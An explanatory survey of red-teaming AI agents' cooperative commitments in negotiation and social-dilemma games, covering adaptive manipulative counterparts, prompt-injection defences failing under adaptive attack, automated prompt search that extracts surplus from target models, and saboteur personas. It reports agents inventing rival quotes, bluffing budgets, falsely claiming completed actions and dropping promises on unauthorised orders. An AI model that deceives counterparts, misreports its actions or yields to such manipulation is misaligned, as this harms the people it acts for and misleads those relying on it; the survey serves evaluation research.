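# Red-teaming cooperative commitments with adversarial counterpart agents

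## Agents, bargaining games and red teaming

Red-teaming a cooperative commitment means testing whether an AI agent that has committed to cooperate still does so when another agent tries to manipulate it. For example, a company might buy computing time through an AI purchasing agent that it has told to deal fairly with suppliers, specifically not to invent rival quotes or break promises. A day's use of one processor is worth $80 to the company and costs the supplier $40 to provide. The supplier has built its own agent to get the highest price it can, using whatever wording works. That agent opens at $95, claims that the marketplace cancels slow negotiations, and presses for an immediate answer.

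The purchasing agent may stay honest and end up paying $79. This is *exploitation*, in which the other agent gains at the purchasing agent's expense but the purchasing agent keeps its commitment to deal fairly. Or the purchasing agent may respond to the pressure by inventing a rival quote of $50 to bring the price down. This saves the company money, but it is *breakage*, because the agent has broken a commitment that nothing released it from. Most published tests measure money, so they would record the $79 but miss the lie.

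The *agent under test* is the agent whose commitment is being tested. A *counterpart* is any agent it deals with, and a counterpart is *adversarial* if someone built it to manipulate the agent under test.

### Models, prompts and principals

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when surrounding software carries out part of that output as actions, feeds the results back as new text, and repeats this until the task ends. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, built a bargaining environment on this pattern. The models act through tool calls, structured commands that make an offer, respond to one or send a message. Only the offers are binding. Offers are kept separate from messages because a scoring program cannot reliably tell whether a price mentioned in conversation is a firm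 offer or just a remark about the market. This separation is also useful for testing commitments. A pledge to cooperate is normally sent as a message, so a tester can compare it with the binding offers in the same transcript.

Most of an agent's standing instructions are in its *system prompt*, text that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation and that the counterpart does not normally see. An airline might use one to stop its customer service agent from discussing the weather. The prompt can also assign a *persona*, a character or disposition for the model to adopt. A persona can greatly change how often a model keeps its promises. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) ran every player on the same small model, Google's Gemma-3-12B. In a repeated game with messages, players with a neutral persona broke 1.1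 per cent of their promises to cooperate, those with a benevolent persona broke none, and those whose prompt told them to deceive broke 84 per cent.

The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, here the company that needs the processor. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, reserves the word for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. A counterpart in a negotiation is not a principal, so Claude should treat any instructions in its messages as information. Anthropic still wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party, without representing that party's interests, and allows it to be suspicious of an agent that is clearly adversarial. This is a limited public commitment to counterparts, which lets Claude bargain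 hard but not lie to get a better price.

### Bargaining over a price

Most of the tests use two families of games, and the purchasing agent's situation belongs to the bargaining family. Its *reservation value* is the highest price it can pay without leaving its principal worse off, $80. The seller's reservation value is the lowest price it can take, $40. Both sides gain at any price in between, a range called the zone of possible agreement. *Surplus* is a party's gain relative to its cost or reservation value. At a price of $55, the buyer's surplus is 80 − 55 = 25 and the seller's is 55 − 40 = 15. The two always add up to 40, so bargaining over a single price only divides a fixed amount. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reservation values in one of its four games, which test agents against profit-seeking opponents.

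A party's *outside option* is what it gets by walking away. Wang and colleagues set it at zero, so a bad deal is easy to recognise because a buyer who pays $90 is $10 worse off than one who refuses. A real buyer may have a better alternative. If a second supplier offers the same processor for $65, walking away is worth 80 − 65 = $15 to the company, and its reservation value drops to $65. A tester who overlooked that supplier would score a $70 deal as a $10 gain when it is a $5 loss. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, defines each party's surplus as the value of the deal minus the value of that party's best alternative, and the "pie" as the sum of the surpluses. Under this definition, the second supplier reduces the pie from $40 to $25.

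Sometimes no price works for both sides. If the processor were worth only $35 to the company, the right outcome would be no deal, and Bergemann and colleagues report that even frontier models sometimes accept deals at a loss or fail to walk away in such cases. They also ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five frontier models, none of them built specifically to manipulate the others. Buyers that conceded quickly got the smallest share of the surplus and closed the fewest deals. An agent can therefore lose a lot of money just by bargaining badly, and a test with an adversarial counterpart has to separate that loss from any loss the manipulation added.

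### Social dilemmas

Agreeing on a price is not enough if either side can take what it was promised and give nothing in return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives an example. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each would most like to have both. Each is better off keeping their own cap whatever the other does, yet both would be happier if they swapped than if both kept their caps. A game in which each player gains by defecting, but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate, is called a *social dilemma*.

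The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, which goes back to an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, put it to 25 language models with these payoffs, the row player's points first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
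| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 point and cooperating earns none. Defecting earns more in both cases, so two players who follow this reasoning each get 1 point, although they would each have got 3 by cooperating.

Repetition changes the incentives, since a player who defects in one round may face retaliation in the next. This deterrent fails in a round that both players know is the last. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro kept its cooperation rate above 54 per cent through round nine and dropped to zero in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in the final round. Over all rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated the most, at 71.5 per cent, and GPT-5 Nano the least, at 1.5 per cent, compared with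 about 37 per cent for people in one-shot experiments. Newer models have since replaced these, and the rates changed a great deal between generations, so the range is more informative than any single figure. The rates measure the models' disposition to cooperate. The prompt set out the rules and the history and asked for a choice, with no undertaking to cooperate, so a model that defected broke no commitment.

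Affonso also found that models with high cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less when they bargained. Conclusions from testing an agent in one family of games may therefore not carry over to the other. A record of cooperation in the table above is weak evidence about how the purchasing agent will treat a supplier.

*The Memory Curse* (2026) uses a public goods game with three players. Each player has 1 point and either keeps it or contributes it to a pool, which is multiplied by 1.5 and split equally among all three. A player gets back only half of each point they contribute, so each does best by keeping their point, but all three end with 1.5 points if everyone contributes and 1 point if nobody does.

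Larger groups can increase the temptation to cheat. In the ten-agent game in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), each token an agent contributes returns only 0.3 of a token to that agent. A cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma can also stop cooperating with a partner who cheats, but a shared pool divides its returns among everyone, so cooperators can't withhold them from a cheat alone. Tirapongprasert and colleagues saw the consequence with Gemma-3-12B. Open messages worked against deceptive players in the two-player game, but in a four-player game over a common resource, the same messages helped a lone deceiver free-ride on the others.

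### Red teaming with fixed and adaptive attacks

*Red teaming* adds an adversary to these games, none of which is adversarial in itself. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to American military simulations of the 1960s that were meant to anticipate Soviet threats. For AI, *STAR* (2024) adopts the definition of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under which red teaming means examining an AI system methodically to find dangerous abilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. Unlike most ordinary users, the prober tries to make the system fail.

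People wrote the early test cases by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) instead had one language model write questions for another, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and uncovered tens of thousands of offensive replies. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2024) had models of the GPT-4 generation play the parties in scored negotiations over several issues, and examined what happened when some of the parties were greedy or adversarial.

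The simplest test of this kind is static. Someone writes a list of manipulative messages, sends each one to the agent under test and counts the failures. A static test takes little effort to run, and its scores are easy to compare because every model receives the same messages. Its weakness is that the list is fixed, so a developer who knows it can train or instruct the agent against precisely those messages. A low failure count is then weak evidence that the agent would resist a new one.

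An *adaptive counterpart* changes its tactics in response to what the agent does. It can adapt within one negotiation, for example by switching from flattery to a false deadline when flattery fails. It can also adapt across many negotiations, if a program reruns the encounter, varies the counterpart's instructions and keeps the versions that worked best. A real seller with money at stake has an incentive to do both.

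Defences can perform much worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measures this gap for prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text the agent reads while working. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the defences that did best against fixed attacks let few of them through, but the success rate rose to as much as 50 per cent once the attacker could watch the outcomes and revise. Evaluators at NIST, the American standards agency, added new attacks to AgentDojo, a public framework for testing whether outsiders can hijack an agent, and often got the agent to follow the malicious instructions. They advised that evaluations need to be adaptive, since red teaming can reveal new weaknesses after developers have addressed the known ones.

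The bargaining evidence matters more here because hijacking an agent is different from out-talking it. Wang and colleagues had two players divide 100 points, with a private cost of 30 each, which left a surplus of 40 to share. If they failed to agree, both got zero. GPT-5.2 played the opponent. With an unoptimised starting prompt, it took between 20 and 22 points on average from each of six target models, close to an even split. The researchers then used an automated search to rewrite the opponent's prompt, selecting for profit against one target at a time. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the opponent's average rose from 20.5 to 65 points. Because the surplus was only 40, the target lost 25 points on average, when it could have refused and lost nothing. Against a target that also ran on GPT-5.2, the opponent's average rose from 20.25 to 39.1.

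The starting opponent in that experiment was a live player rather than a fixed list, so the comparison isolates what the search added. The points are money, and the targets had made no commitments to anyone, so the result is strong evidence of exploitation but no evidence about broken commitments.

Adaptive testing has no clear stopping point. A counterpart that fails fifty times might succeed on the next attempt, so a clean result means only that this search, with this much effort, found no successful attack. Two such results are comparable only if the *attack budget* was the same, meaning all the resources and information the counterpart was allowed to use.

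Suppose the company wants to test its purchasing agent in an *arena*, a simulated setting with fixed rules and scored outcomes, before using it with suppliers. It has three questions to answer. Does failure mean a price above $80, a poor share of the surplus, or a lie about a rival quote? Does the seller's agent get one conversation or ten thousand, and can it see the buyer's instructions? How well does the purchasing agent's score in the arena predict how it will behave with real suppliers and real money?

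## What a cooperative commitment is and what breaks it

Whether an invented rival quote counts as a failure depends on what the purchasing agent had committed to, to whom, and what would have released it from that commitment. *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) describes a commitment as a relation with four parts. The *debtor* makes the commitment and the *creditor* receives it. The *discharge condition* is what the debtor has to bring about, and the *context* is the group whose rules apply and which settles disputes. If the purchasing agent tells the supplier that it will buy a day of processor time at $60, the agent is the debtor, the supplier is the creditor, the purchase is the discharge condition and the marketplace is the context.

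Singh gives the terms for ending a commitment as much weight as the terms for satisfying it. The creditor or the context can *release* the debtor. The debtor can *cancel*, but only as far as the commitment's terms and the group's policies allow. For example, a supplier that writes "never mind, we have sold out" has released the purchasing agent from its commitment to buy. If the agent instead writes "never mind, we found something cheaper", it has tried to cancel, and whether it can depends on those terms and policies.

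Commitments in trade are also usually conditional, for example a promise to pay once the processor is running. *Breakage* then requires that the condition has come true and the debtor still has not performed. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* models this as a life cycle in which cancelling before the condition comes true terminates the commitment and cancelling afterwards violates it. A tester who wants early cancellation to count as breakage has to write that into the terms.

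Before the first run, a tester needs to specify the commitment's content, its creditor, and the conditions that release the agent. The agent breaks the commitment if it acts against the content when none of those conditions holds. Singh insists on judging this by what happened in the world, without looking into any agent's mind. Singh's later essay, *Commitments in multiagent systems*, shows why with the example of an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline cannot have the goal of boarding everyone, but it is committed to every ticket holder and owes compensation if too many turn up. In the same way, a tester can establish that an agent broke its commitment without knowing what it intended.

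Cristiano Castelfranchi, who brought social psychology into this field, set a stricter standard. By Singh's account, he required the creditor to want the promised thing, both sides to know this, and the creditor to accept the commitment. Singh objects that a professor who offers a student a research position by letter is committed as soon as the letter is mailed. A tester who applies Castelfranchi's standard will count fewer commitments, because agents often make promises in chat that nobody acknowledges.

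*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) takes a workable middle position on when to code a negotiated agreement as abandoned. The agent must have publicly stated something specific enough for its partner to rely on, and then acted in a materially different way. Private reasoning does not count as a commitment, and a misunderstanding about what the promise meant does not count as abandonment. The rule also clears any agent that publicly retracts first, which is too lenient for a test of commitments, because an agent that retracts openly has still broken its word unless the terms let it cancel.

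### Instructions, dispositions, promises and contracts

Agents can acquire something that looks like a commitment in several ways, and the creditor is different in each.

The company uses its system prompt to instruct the purchasing agent not to invent rival quotes. This is an *instructed policy*, and its creditor is the company, although the supplier benefits. In a parallel case from Singh, a shipper commits to a merchant to deliver a parcel to a customer, and the creditor is the merchant, although the customer receives the parcel. So the company can lift the rule, but the supplier cannot, however often it writes that "everyone exaggerates here".

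A *trained disposition* is a tendency that a model has from its training, without any instruction or promise, so it has no creditor. Singh makes the same point about an agent that adopts a personal policy of helping whoever asks. Each request the agent accepts creates a commitment, but it has not committed to anyone that it will stay helpful. Affonso's cooperation rates measure such dispositions. If a counterpart's pressure lowers one of these rates, the tester has found *drift* (a change in the agent's dispositions during the interaction) rather than a broken commitment. When a developer publishes how its model will treat counterparts, they can rely on that statement, but the undertaking is the developer's.

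In a *public promise*, the agent itself tells the counterpart what it will do. J. L. Austin classed promising among the acts people perform by speaking, and John Searle developed the idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), philosophers still disagree about why promises bind. Some think that promising gives the other person authority over what the speaker does. T. M. Scanlon thinks that a promise binds because the speaker has deliberately led someone to count on it, and that it stops binding if that person consents. On both accounts, the person who received the promise, here the supplier, can release the speaker from it. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tests such promises using public announcements in one-shot games.

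A *contract* adds a consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law* quotes the standard American definition of a contract as a promise, or set of promises, that the law backs with a remedy or recognises as a duty. A marketplace can do something similar with a deposit or a penalty. Suppose the purchasing agent has promised to buy a processor at $60 and a second supplier then offers the same one for $50. Breaking the promise saves the company 60 − 50 = $10. If the agent would also forfeit a $15 deposit, breaking the promise costs the company 15 − 10 = $5. An agent that keeps its promise under those terms may only be avoiding the loss, so the result is weak evidence about how it would treat a bare promise. If the $15 is instead a cancellation fee that buys the right to leave, an agent that pays it and leaves has met a release condition.

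### Four outcomes that tests often merge

Suppose the purchasing agent has promised to buy a day of processor time, with delivery on Monday and payment on Tuesday. It could end up in any of these positions:

| Outcome | What happens | Did the agent break its commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| Breakage | The supplier delivers and the agent withholds payment | Yes |
| Exploitation with the commitment kept | The supplier talks the agent up to $79, and the agent pays as promised | No |
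| Justified withdrawal | The supplier never delivers, and the agent withholds payment | No, if payment was conditional on delivery |
| Promise that could never be kept | The agent promises to pay at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, but nothing will start it running then | The fault was in making the promise |

Tests that score money or count missed payments do not isolate broken commitments. Scoring money records a broken commitment as a gain for the company and exploitation as a loss. A count of missed payments groups broken commitments with justified withdrawals and promises that were impossible to keep.

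Justified withdrawal needs some limit, or an agent could excuse any withdrawal by saying that it did not trust the other side. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes argued that where no power enforces agreements, reasonable suspicion frees the party who has to perform first, but only if the suspicion rests on something that arose after the agreement. His reason was that anything that did not stop a person from promising cannot excuse them from performing. Under this rule, the purchasing agent could not cite the general unreliability of suppliers, since it knew about that when it promised, but it could cite a delivery missed after the agreement.

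### Promises an agent cannot keep

Searle held that a promise presupposes that the speaker can do what was promised. In 1625, the jurist Hugo Grotius had already made the validity of a promise depend on the promiser's power to perform it, in his chapter *On Promises*. Language-model agents fail this condition in a new way, because a model often has no information about whether it will run again after the conversation ends.

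Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, measured how often agents make empty promises, which they define as promises that nothing in the agent's tools or runtime could carry out. They sort the causes into three types. The agent may lack the means ("I'll email you the summary", with no email tool). It may not be running at the promised time ("I'll remind you tomorrow", with no scheduler). Or it may have promised something that only a third party can do ("a colleague will call you"), with no way to pass on the request. A tester can detect all three as soon as the agent makes the promise, by comparing that single reply with the agent's configuration.

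The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests that invite a promise of later action, such as a reminder to pay the rent. They sent each request to models in five setups. One had no tools, and another had only basic tools such as a clock and a calculator. The other three had the basic tools plus one of scheduling, memory across conversations, or the ability to hand a case to human staff. In half of the runs, the system prompt also stated what the agent could and could not do after its reply. A reply failed if it contained an empty promise, claimed an action that had not happened, or promised something feasible without making the necessary tool call.

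With no tools and no such statement, four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9 per cent of replies. Most of these failures were empty promises (37.2 per cent of all replies), and the rest were false claims such as "Done! I've set a reminder" (8.7 per cent). Qwen3.5 9B had the lowest failure rate, at 35.5 per cent, and Ministral 3 14B had the highest, at 59.7 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4 per cent of replies. Its rate was lower mostly because it told the user that it could not do what they asked.

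A scheduler reduced the small models' failures to 14.8 per cent but made a different fault possible. In 7.6 per cent of the cases where a promise was feasible but needed a tool call, the model promised and never made the call. This figure excludes replies that were really asking the user for a missing detail. The agent could still keep such a promise, so it is not empty, but it becomes an ordinary broken promise if the agent does nothing before the deadline.

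Tang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Stating the agent's limits in the prompt** cut failures by 20.9 percentage points where there were no tools, and made no difference where there was a scheduler.
- **Ordering the model to call the right tool or decline** cut failures by 40.6 points without tools but only 4.4 with a scheduler, where the models also wrongly refused 8.8 points more of the requests they could have served.
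- **Checking each reply and having the model rewrite the faulty ones** cut failures by 42.5 points without tools and 12.5 with a scheduler, and raised wrongful refusals by only 0.8 points in the scheduler setup.

The 45.9 per cent failure rate is probably too high, because the automatic checker sometimes flagged honest replies. Correcting for that, without adding the failures the checker missed, gives a lower bound of 31.5 per cent. Just over half of the requests came from templates, and the failure rate on requests taken from real voice-assistant commands was 26.2 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol was both the judge and one of the tested models, so its own figure is less reliable.

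Nobody in this experiment tried to manipulate the models, but a hostile supplier could exploit the same weakness by asking the purchasing agent to "just promise to confirm at nine tomorrow" and then treating its silence as a breach. A tester who counted that silence as breakage would wrongly attribute it to the agent's disposition, when the cause is that the agent has no scheduler.

### Hard cases

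**The counterpart lies about a release.** This can happen when the creditor, the party to whom the commitment is owed, is someone other than the counterpart. For example, a supplier might write that the company has dropped its rule against invented quotes when the rule still stands. An agent that then invents a quote has broken its commitment, even though it was deceived. If the agent had made the promise to the supplier, the supplier could release it by saying "you're free to go", whatever the supplier was thinking, because a creditor releases a debtor by saying so.

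Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested a milder version in a simulated office chat. An assistant promised one colleague to do something, such as book a room, and another colleague later tried to call it off. The researchers hold that a second-hand report ("Alice told me she doesn't need it") does not release the assistant, which should ask Alice instead. With no stated policy on cancellations, GPT-6.1 Sol asked in 44 per cent of such cases and Qwen3.8-27B in 32 per cent, while the four other models asked in at most 10 per cent. When the models were given a paragraph saying who could cancel, the rates rose to between 49 and 100 per cent. Much of the failure therefore came from not knowing the rule, so a tester should record whether the agent had been told it.

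**The promise came from fraud or a threat.** Most philosophical accounts require a promise to be voluntary. John Rawls also required it to be deliberate, and Grotius discussed how far promises bind when they are made in error or extorted by fear. If the purchasing agent promised to pay $79 only because the supplier had invented a deadline, it is reasonable to treat the promise as void, and the agent doesn't break a commitment by backing out when it discovers the lie. A promise made under ordinary hard bargaining still stands, for example when the supplier truthfully says it has other buyers. Fraud is easier to tell from hard bargaining in an arena than in a real market, because the tester knows which of the counterpart's statements were false.

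**Keeping the promise harms the principal.** After the agent has promised to buy at $60, the company's project shrinks and the processor is worth only $35 to it. Buying now would lose the company $25. The loss doesn't release the agent from its promise, because a promise that lapsed whenever it became expensive would give the supplier no assurance. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) describes a supplier run by Claude Opus 5 that delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then deliberately broke its commitment by stopping. Cases of severe harm are harder to judge, because both Rawls and Scanlon accept that special circumstances can justify breaking a promise. An agent may also have promised something its principal never authorised. In such cases, the clearest record is that the agent broke its commitment and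 had a justification, with the tester deciding before the run how much harm is enough to justify it.

**The agent keeps the wording of its commitment but defeats the purpose.** An agent that has promised not to invent rival quotes might write, "You would be surprised what people are charging this week." It has not invented a quote, but the supplier may well believe there is one. Singh distinguishes a commitment to make the sky green from a commitment to make it *look* green to the creditor. The tester can similarly choose to ban invented quotes or to ban creating false beliefs about quotes. The broader ban covers this message but is harder to score, because someone has to judge what the supplier would have believed. Under the narrower ban, the accurate verdict is that the agent kept its commitment but still misled the supplier.

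### Why counting every defection is a mistake

The simplest way to score a test is to count every run in which the agent under test defects. The argument that this makes the test invalid runs as follows:

1. A test of cooperative commitments is valid only if its score depends on how often the agent breaks them.
2. Many cooperative commitments bind the agent only while the other party does its part.
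3. An agent that withdraws after the other party defects has therefore not broken a commitment of this kind.
4. An adversarial counterpart often defects, so these tests will contain many such withdrawals.
5. A count of all defections includes the withdrawals.
6. The count can therefore be high for an agent that broke nothing, and low for an agent that let itself be exploited.

In Sajja and Zimmermann's simulation, a customer and a supplier carry out a contract over eleven weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. One programmed player, the *conditional complier*, follows the contract until it sees a violation and then stops. Another, the *exploiter*, never performs. Across 180 contracts against the exploiter, the conditional complier defected in 74.4 per cent of games as the customer and in all of them as the supplier, always in response to the exploiter's own defection. A raw count of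 defections would therefore rank an agent that is faithful by design among the worst in the test.

Claude Opus 5, playing the customer against the same exploiter, defected in only 66.7 per cent of games. A raw count of defections would rate it the more faithful of the two, but would miss that it kept complying in 22.2 per cent of the turns after the supplier's defection and ended 15.8 points worse off than the conditional complier would have. The gap between the two defection rates could be partly chance, but the loss is too large for that.

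The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which does not hold for every commitment. The company told its agent not to invent quotes and made no exception for cases where the supplier lies first. Each invented quote therefore breaks the commitment whatever the supplier did, and a simple count is correct. The argument does apply to reciprocal commitments, such as payment for delivery, but the terms must specify how serious a default has to be to release the other party. A processor that comes online an hour late hardly frees the company from paying for the whole day.

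A high cooperation rate can also conceal bad faith, because an agent can cooperate for several rounds and then exploit the trust it has built up. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the agent's moves, its messages and the reasons it gives for its moves, and checks whether the three agree.

The main objection to excusing withdrawals is that conditional commitments are easy to abuse. If a default by the other side frees the agent, a counterpart can fake one. A rival supplier might tell the purchasing agent that the first supplier has gone bankrupt to get the agent to drop the $60 deal. The agent can also abuse the condition by inventing a default.

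Wei and colleagues' experiment suggests that the first danger is real. In tests that again had no stated policy, a colleague with no authority over a promise directly told the assistant to drop it. Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89 per cent of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83 per cent. Forgetting explains some of these cases but leaves a large share unexplained, since the two models also dropped promises that nobody had cancelled in 31 and 17 per cent of runs respectively.

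Making every commitment unconditional would remove this attack, but it would leave the agent performing for a partner that does nothing in return. As a supplier facing the exploiter, Claude Opus 5 lost an average of 19.6 points before it stopped delivering, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol stopped at once and lost nothing. It is better to release the agent from its commitment only if the partner has actually defaulted, and to have the agent check any report of a default before acting on it. The tester can then run the same encounter once with a real default and once with a faked one. The agent should withdraw only when the default is real, so an agent that always withdraws or never does will fail one of the two tests.

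Records of promises need a rule about who can change them. Wei and colleagues let five of their models keep a written ledger of their promises. With no stated policy on cancellations, the models recorded an unauthorised cancellation as a genuine release in 42 to 85 per cent of runs. Adding the policy reduced this to zero for GPT-6 Luna and 1 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B, but Llama-3.1-8B still recorded a false release in 68 per cent. The cancellations came from ordinary colleagues following a script, and a supplier that forges its evidence would be harder to resist.

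## Counterparts instructed to manipulate

The simplest way to build an adversarial counterpart is to write its instructions in plain language. A tester could add a sentence to the supplier's system prompt telling it to plead poverty or invent deadlines, then run the supplier against the purchasing agent. The sentence can assign a *role*, such as bully or saboteur, and leave the choice of moves to the model, or it can prescribe a *tactic*, a particular move or story. Neither requires training the model, and anyone who reads the prompt can see what the counterpart was meant to do.

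### Greedy parties and saboteurs

The negotiation games of Abdelnabi and colleagues are an early example. Six parties negotiate over a project such as an airport. One proposes the project, one funds it and can veto it, and the others want benefits from it, limits on it or no project at all. They negotiate five issues, with 720 possible packages. Each party has secret scores for the options, up to a total of 100, and a minimum score it will accept. After 24 turns the proposer makes a final offer, which normally passes if it meets the minimum of at least five parties, including the proposer and the funder.

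The researchers set each party's role in its prompt. Compromising parties should prefer any deal above their minimum to no deal, and accommodate the others. Greedy parties should maximise their own score while still aiming for a deal. The adversarial party gains more from a collapse than from any deal, and its prompt suggests isolating one party by pushing packages that this party would oppose and others might support. No prompt says which packages to propose. With GPT-4 in every seat, the games ended in a valid deal at these rates:

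| Roles | Valid final deal |
|---|---|
| All six parties compromising | 81% |
| Two greedy parties that benefit from the project | 65% |
| Saboteur that picks its own target | 63% |
| Saboteur with an assigned target | 58% |
| One greedy party that wants limits on the project | 57% |
| Greedy proposer | 27% |

With about 20 games per row, the drop from 81 to 63 per cent could be chance, but the drop to 27 per cent is too large for that. So the greedy proposer, which was still trying to reach a deal, did more damage than a saboteur. It also had more power, because the proposer writes the final offer. A tester comparing two hostile roles therefore has to give both the same position in the game.

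The compromising agents often sided with the majority against a saboteur that chose its own target. A saboteur with an assigned target did better, especially when its preferences matched those of the proposer and the funder, and the target ended up with a lower score. Greedy parties sometimes got an outsized share of the final deal. In those games, the other agents followed their instructions to accommodate everyone, so the greedy parties were exploiting agents that kept their commitment. GPT-3.5 could not make proposals that fit the same roles, so a weak model with a hostile prompt may not test the other agents' commitments.

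Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, adapted these games to test whether agents that repeatedly face a saboteur learn to work around it. Five parties play 20 games in a row, each about a new project. They take turns proposing packages, and a package passes if four of the five accept it. One party secretly prefers no deal and must justify its votes in ways that fit its cover, such as an aviation safety body. Every game contains packages that all four honest parties could accept, so they can always outvote the saboteur.

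After each game, every agent gave each of the others a trust score between 0 and 1, and only these scores carried over to the next game. By the fifth game of the main setting, the agents ranked the saboteur as the least trustworthy party in 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments. However, the trust scores produced no statistically significant increase in how often groups reached agreement. Groups running on Grok 4.1 Fast agreed in 41.5 per cent of games without the scores and in 41 to 46.5 per cent with them, depending on how the agents calculated the scores. Groups running on Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed in 47 per cent of games without the scores and in 47 to 53 per cent with them.

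Most of the failed games were near misses, in which an honest party proposed a package that every honest party could accept, but one of them voted no along with the saboteur. In the main setting this happened in around 90 per cent of the failed Gemini games with trust scores, and in up to 48 per cent of the Grok ones. The honest party that voted no was a hard bargainer, an agent prompted to hold out for more than its minimum. It had usually identified the saboteur, but in its private reasoning it recognised in only 0.8 per cent of cases that the saboteur's no made its own vote decisive.

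The researchers then added instructions on how to use the scores. Grok's agreement rate rose by 9 to 23 points over the version without scores, while Gemini's did not change significantly in the main setting. The instructions might also have improved the scores themselves, so the researchers ran a control that gave Grok agents the instructions along with scores formed without the instructions. In a second setting with only one hard bargainer, the control raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 points, so the agents had already had useful information and had not acted on it. In the main setting, the control raised agreement by only 3.5 to 8 points, which could be chance.

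A tester should score whether an agent detects manipulation separately from how it acts, because a purchasing agent might note in its reasoning that the supplier's deadline is probably false and still pay $79.

The results also depend on which model plays the saboteur. In most of these runs all five parties used the same model, so changing the agents under test also changed the saboteur. DeepSeek V4 Flash groups agreed in 94.5 per cent of games, which could mean that the honest agents coped well or that the saboteur was ineffective. When Sarker and colleagues mixed the models, agents identified a Gemini saboteur in 96.6 to 98.8 per cent of assessments and a Grok saboteur in 89.2 to 96 per cent. Comparing agents fairly requires using the same counterpart model throughout.

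### Begging, insulting and unyielding sellers

The effect of a hostile manner is easier to see in two-party bargaining. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B to buy 802 real products from a seller with no particular personality. They then changed the seller's prompt to create three personas the buyer had not met in training. The begging seller pleads desperately for a higher price, the insulting one threatens and abuses the buyer, and the unyielding one refuses nearly every offer.

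The buyer's reward is the share of the gap between the seller's cost and its own budget that it keeps. If the purchasing agent pays $55 for the processor, its reward is (80 − 55) / (80 − 40) = 0.625. Walking away earns 0. A buyer that offers more than its budget gets −1, and the game ends. The average rewards were:

| Seller | Qwen3-30B before training | Qwen3-30B after training | GPT-5.4, high reasoning |
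|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.013 | 0.766 | 0.402 |
| Begging | −0.017 | 0.695 | 0.380 |
| Insulting | −0.158 | 0.499 | 0.126 |
| Unyielding | −0.369 | 0.117 | −0.001 |

Most of GPT-5.4's shortfall against the begging seller came from ordinary bargaining. It already trailed the trained buyer by 0.36 against a neutral seller, and it lost only 0.02 when the seller begged. This suggests that "artificial empathy", to which Liu and colleagues attribute the weak results of general-purpose models against the begging seller, explains little of GPT-5.4's result. The model lost much more, about 0.28, when the seller insulted it.

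The unyielding seller is a doubtful test of manipulation because a seller that refuses almost everything leaves the buyer little to gain. GPT-5.4 earned −0.001 against it, almost the same as it would have earned by leaving. Against all three personas, the untrained Qwen3-30B earned less than it would have by leaving, partly because it sometimes offered more than its budget. It did this in about 10 per cent of games even with the neutral seller.

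Training clearly protected the buyer's money, but it may also have made the buyer less honest. In one transcript, the trained buyer had a budget of $56, opened at $10 and told the seller it could pay no more than $30. Under the reward, this bluff counts as good bargaining. If the company had told its purchasing agent not to misstate its limit, the same message would break that commitment, and this kind of training would make the agent harder to exploit but less faithful to what it had committed to.

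### A tournament of persuaders

A tester also has to choose a model to play the counterpart, and might assume the model that is hardest to manipulate is also the best manipulator. *AREG* (Adversarial Resource Extraction Game; Sakhawat and Sadab, 2026) compares the two skills in eight models. In each game, the defender tries to keep $100 from a lottery win. The persuader has ten turns to talk the defender out of the money and cannot see how much is left. Each model played every other model five times in each role, for 280 games in all.

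Another model instance, Grok 4.1 Fast, acts as the judge and counts only money that the defender explicitly hands over on the spot. A manual check of 45 games found no errors. The rule makes the money easy to count, but it leaves out every promise to pay later, which a test of commitments would need to record.

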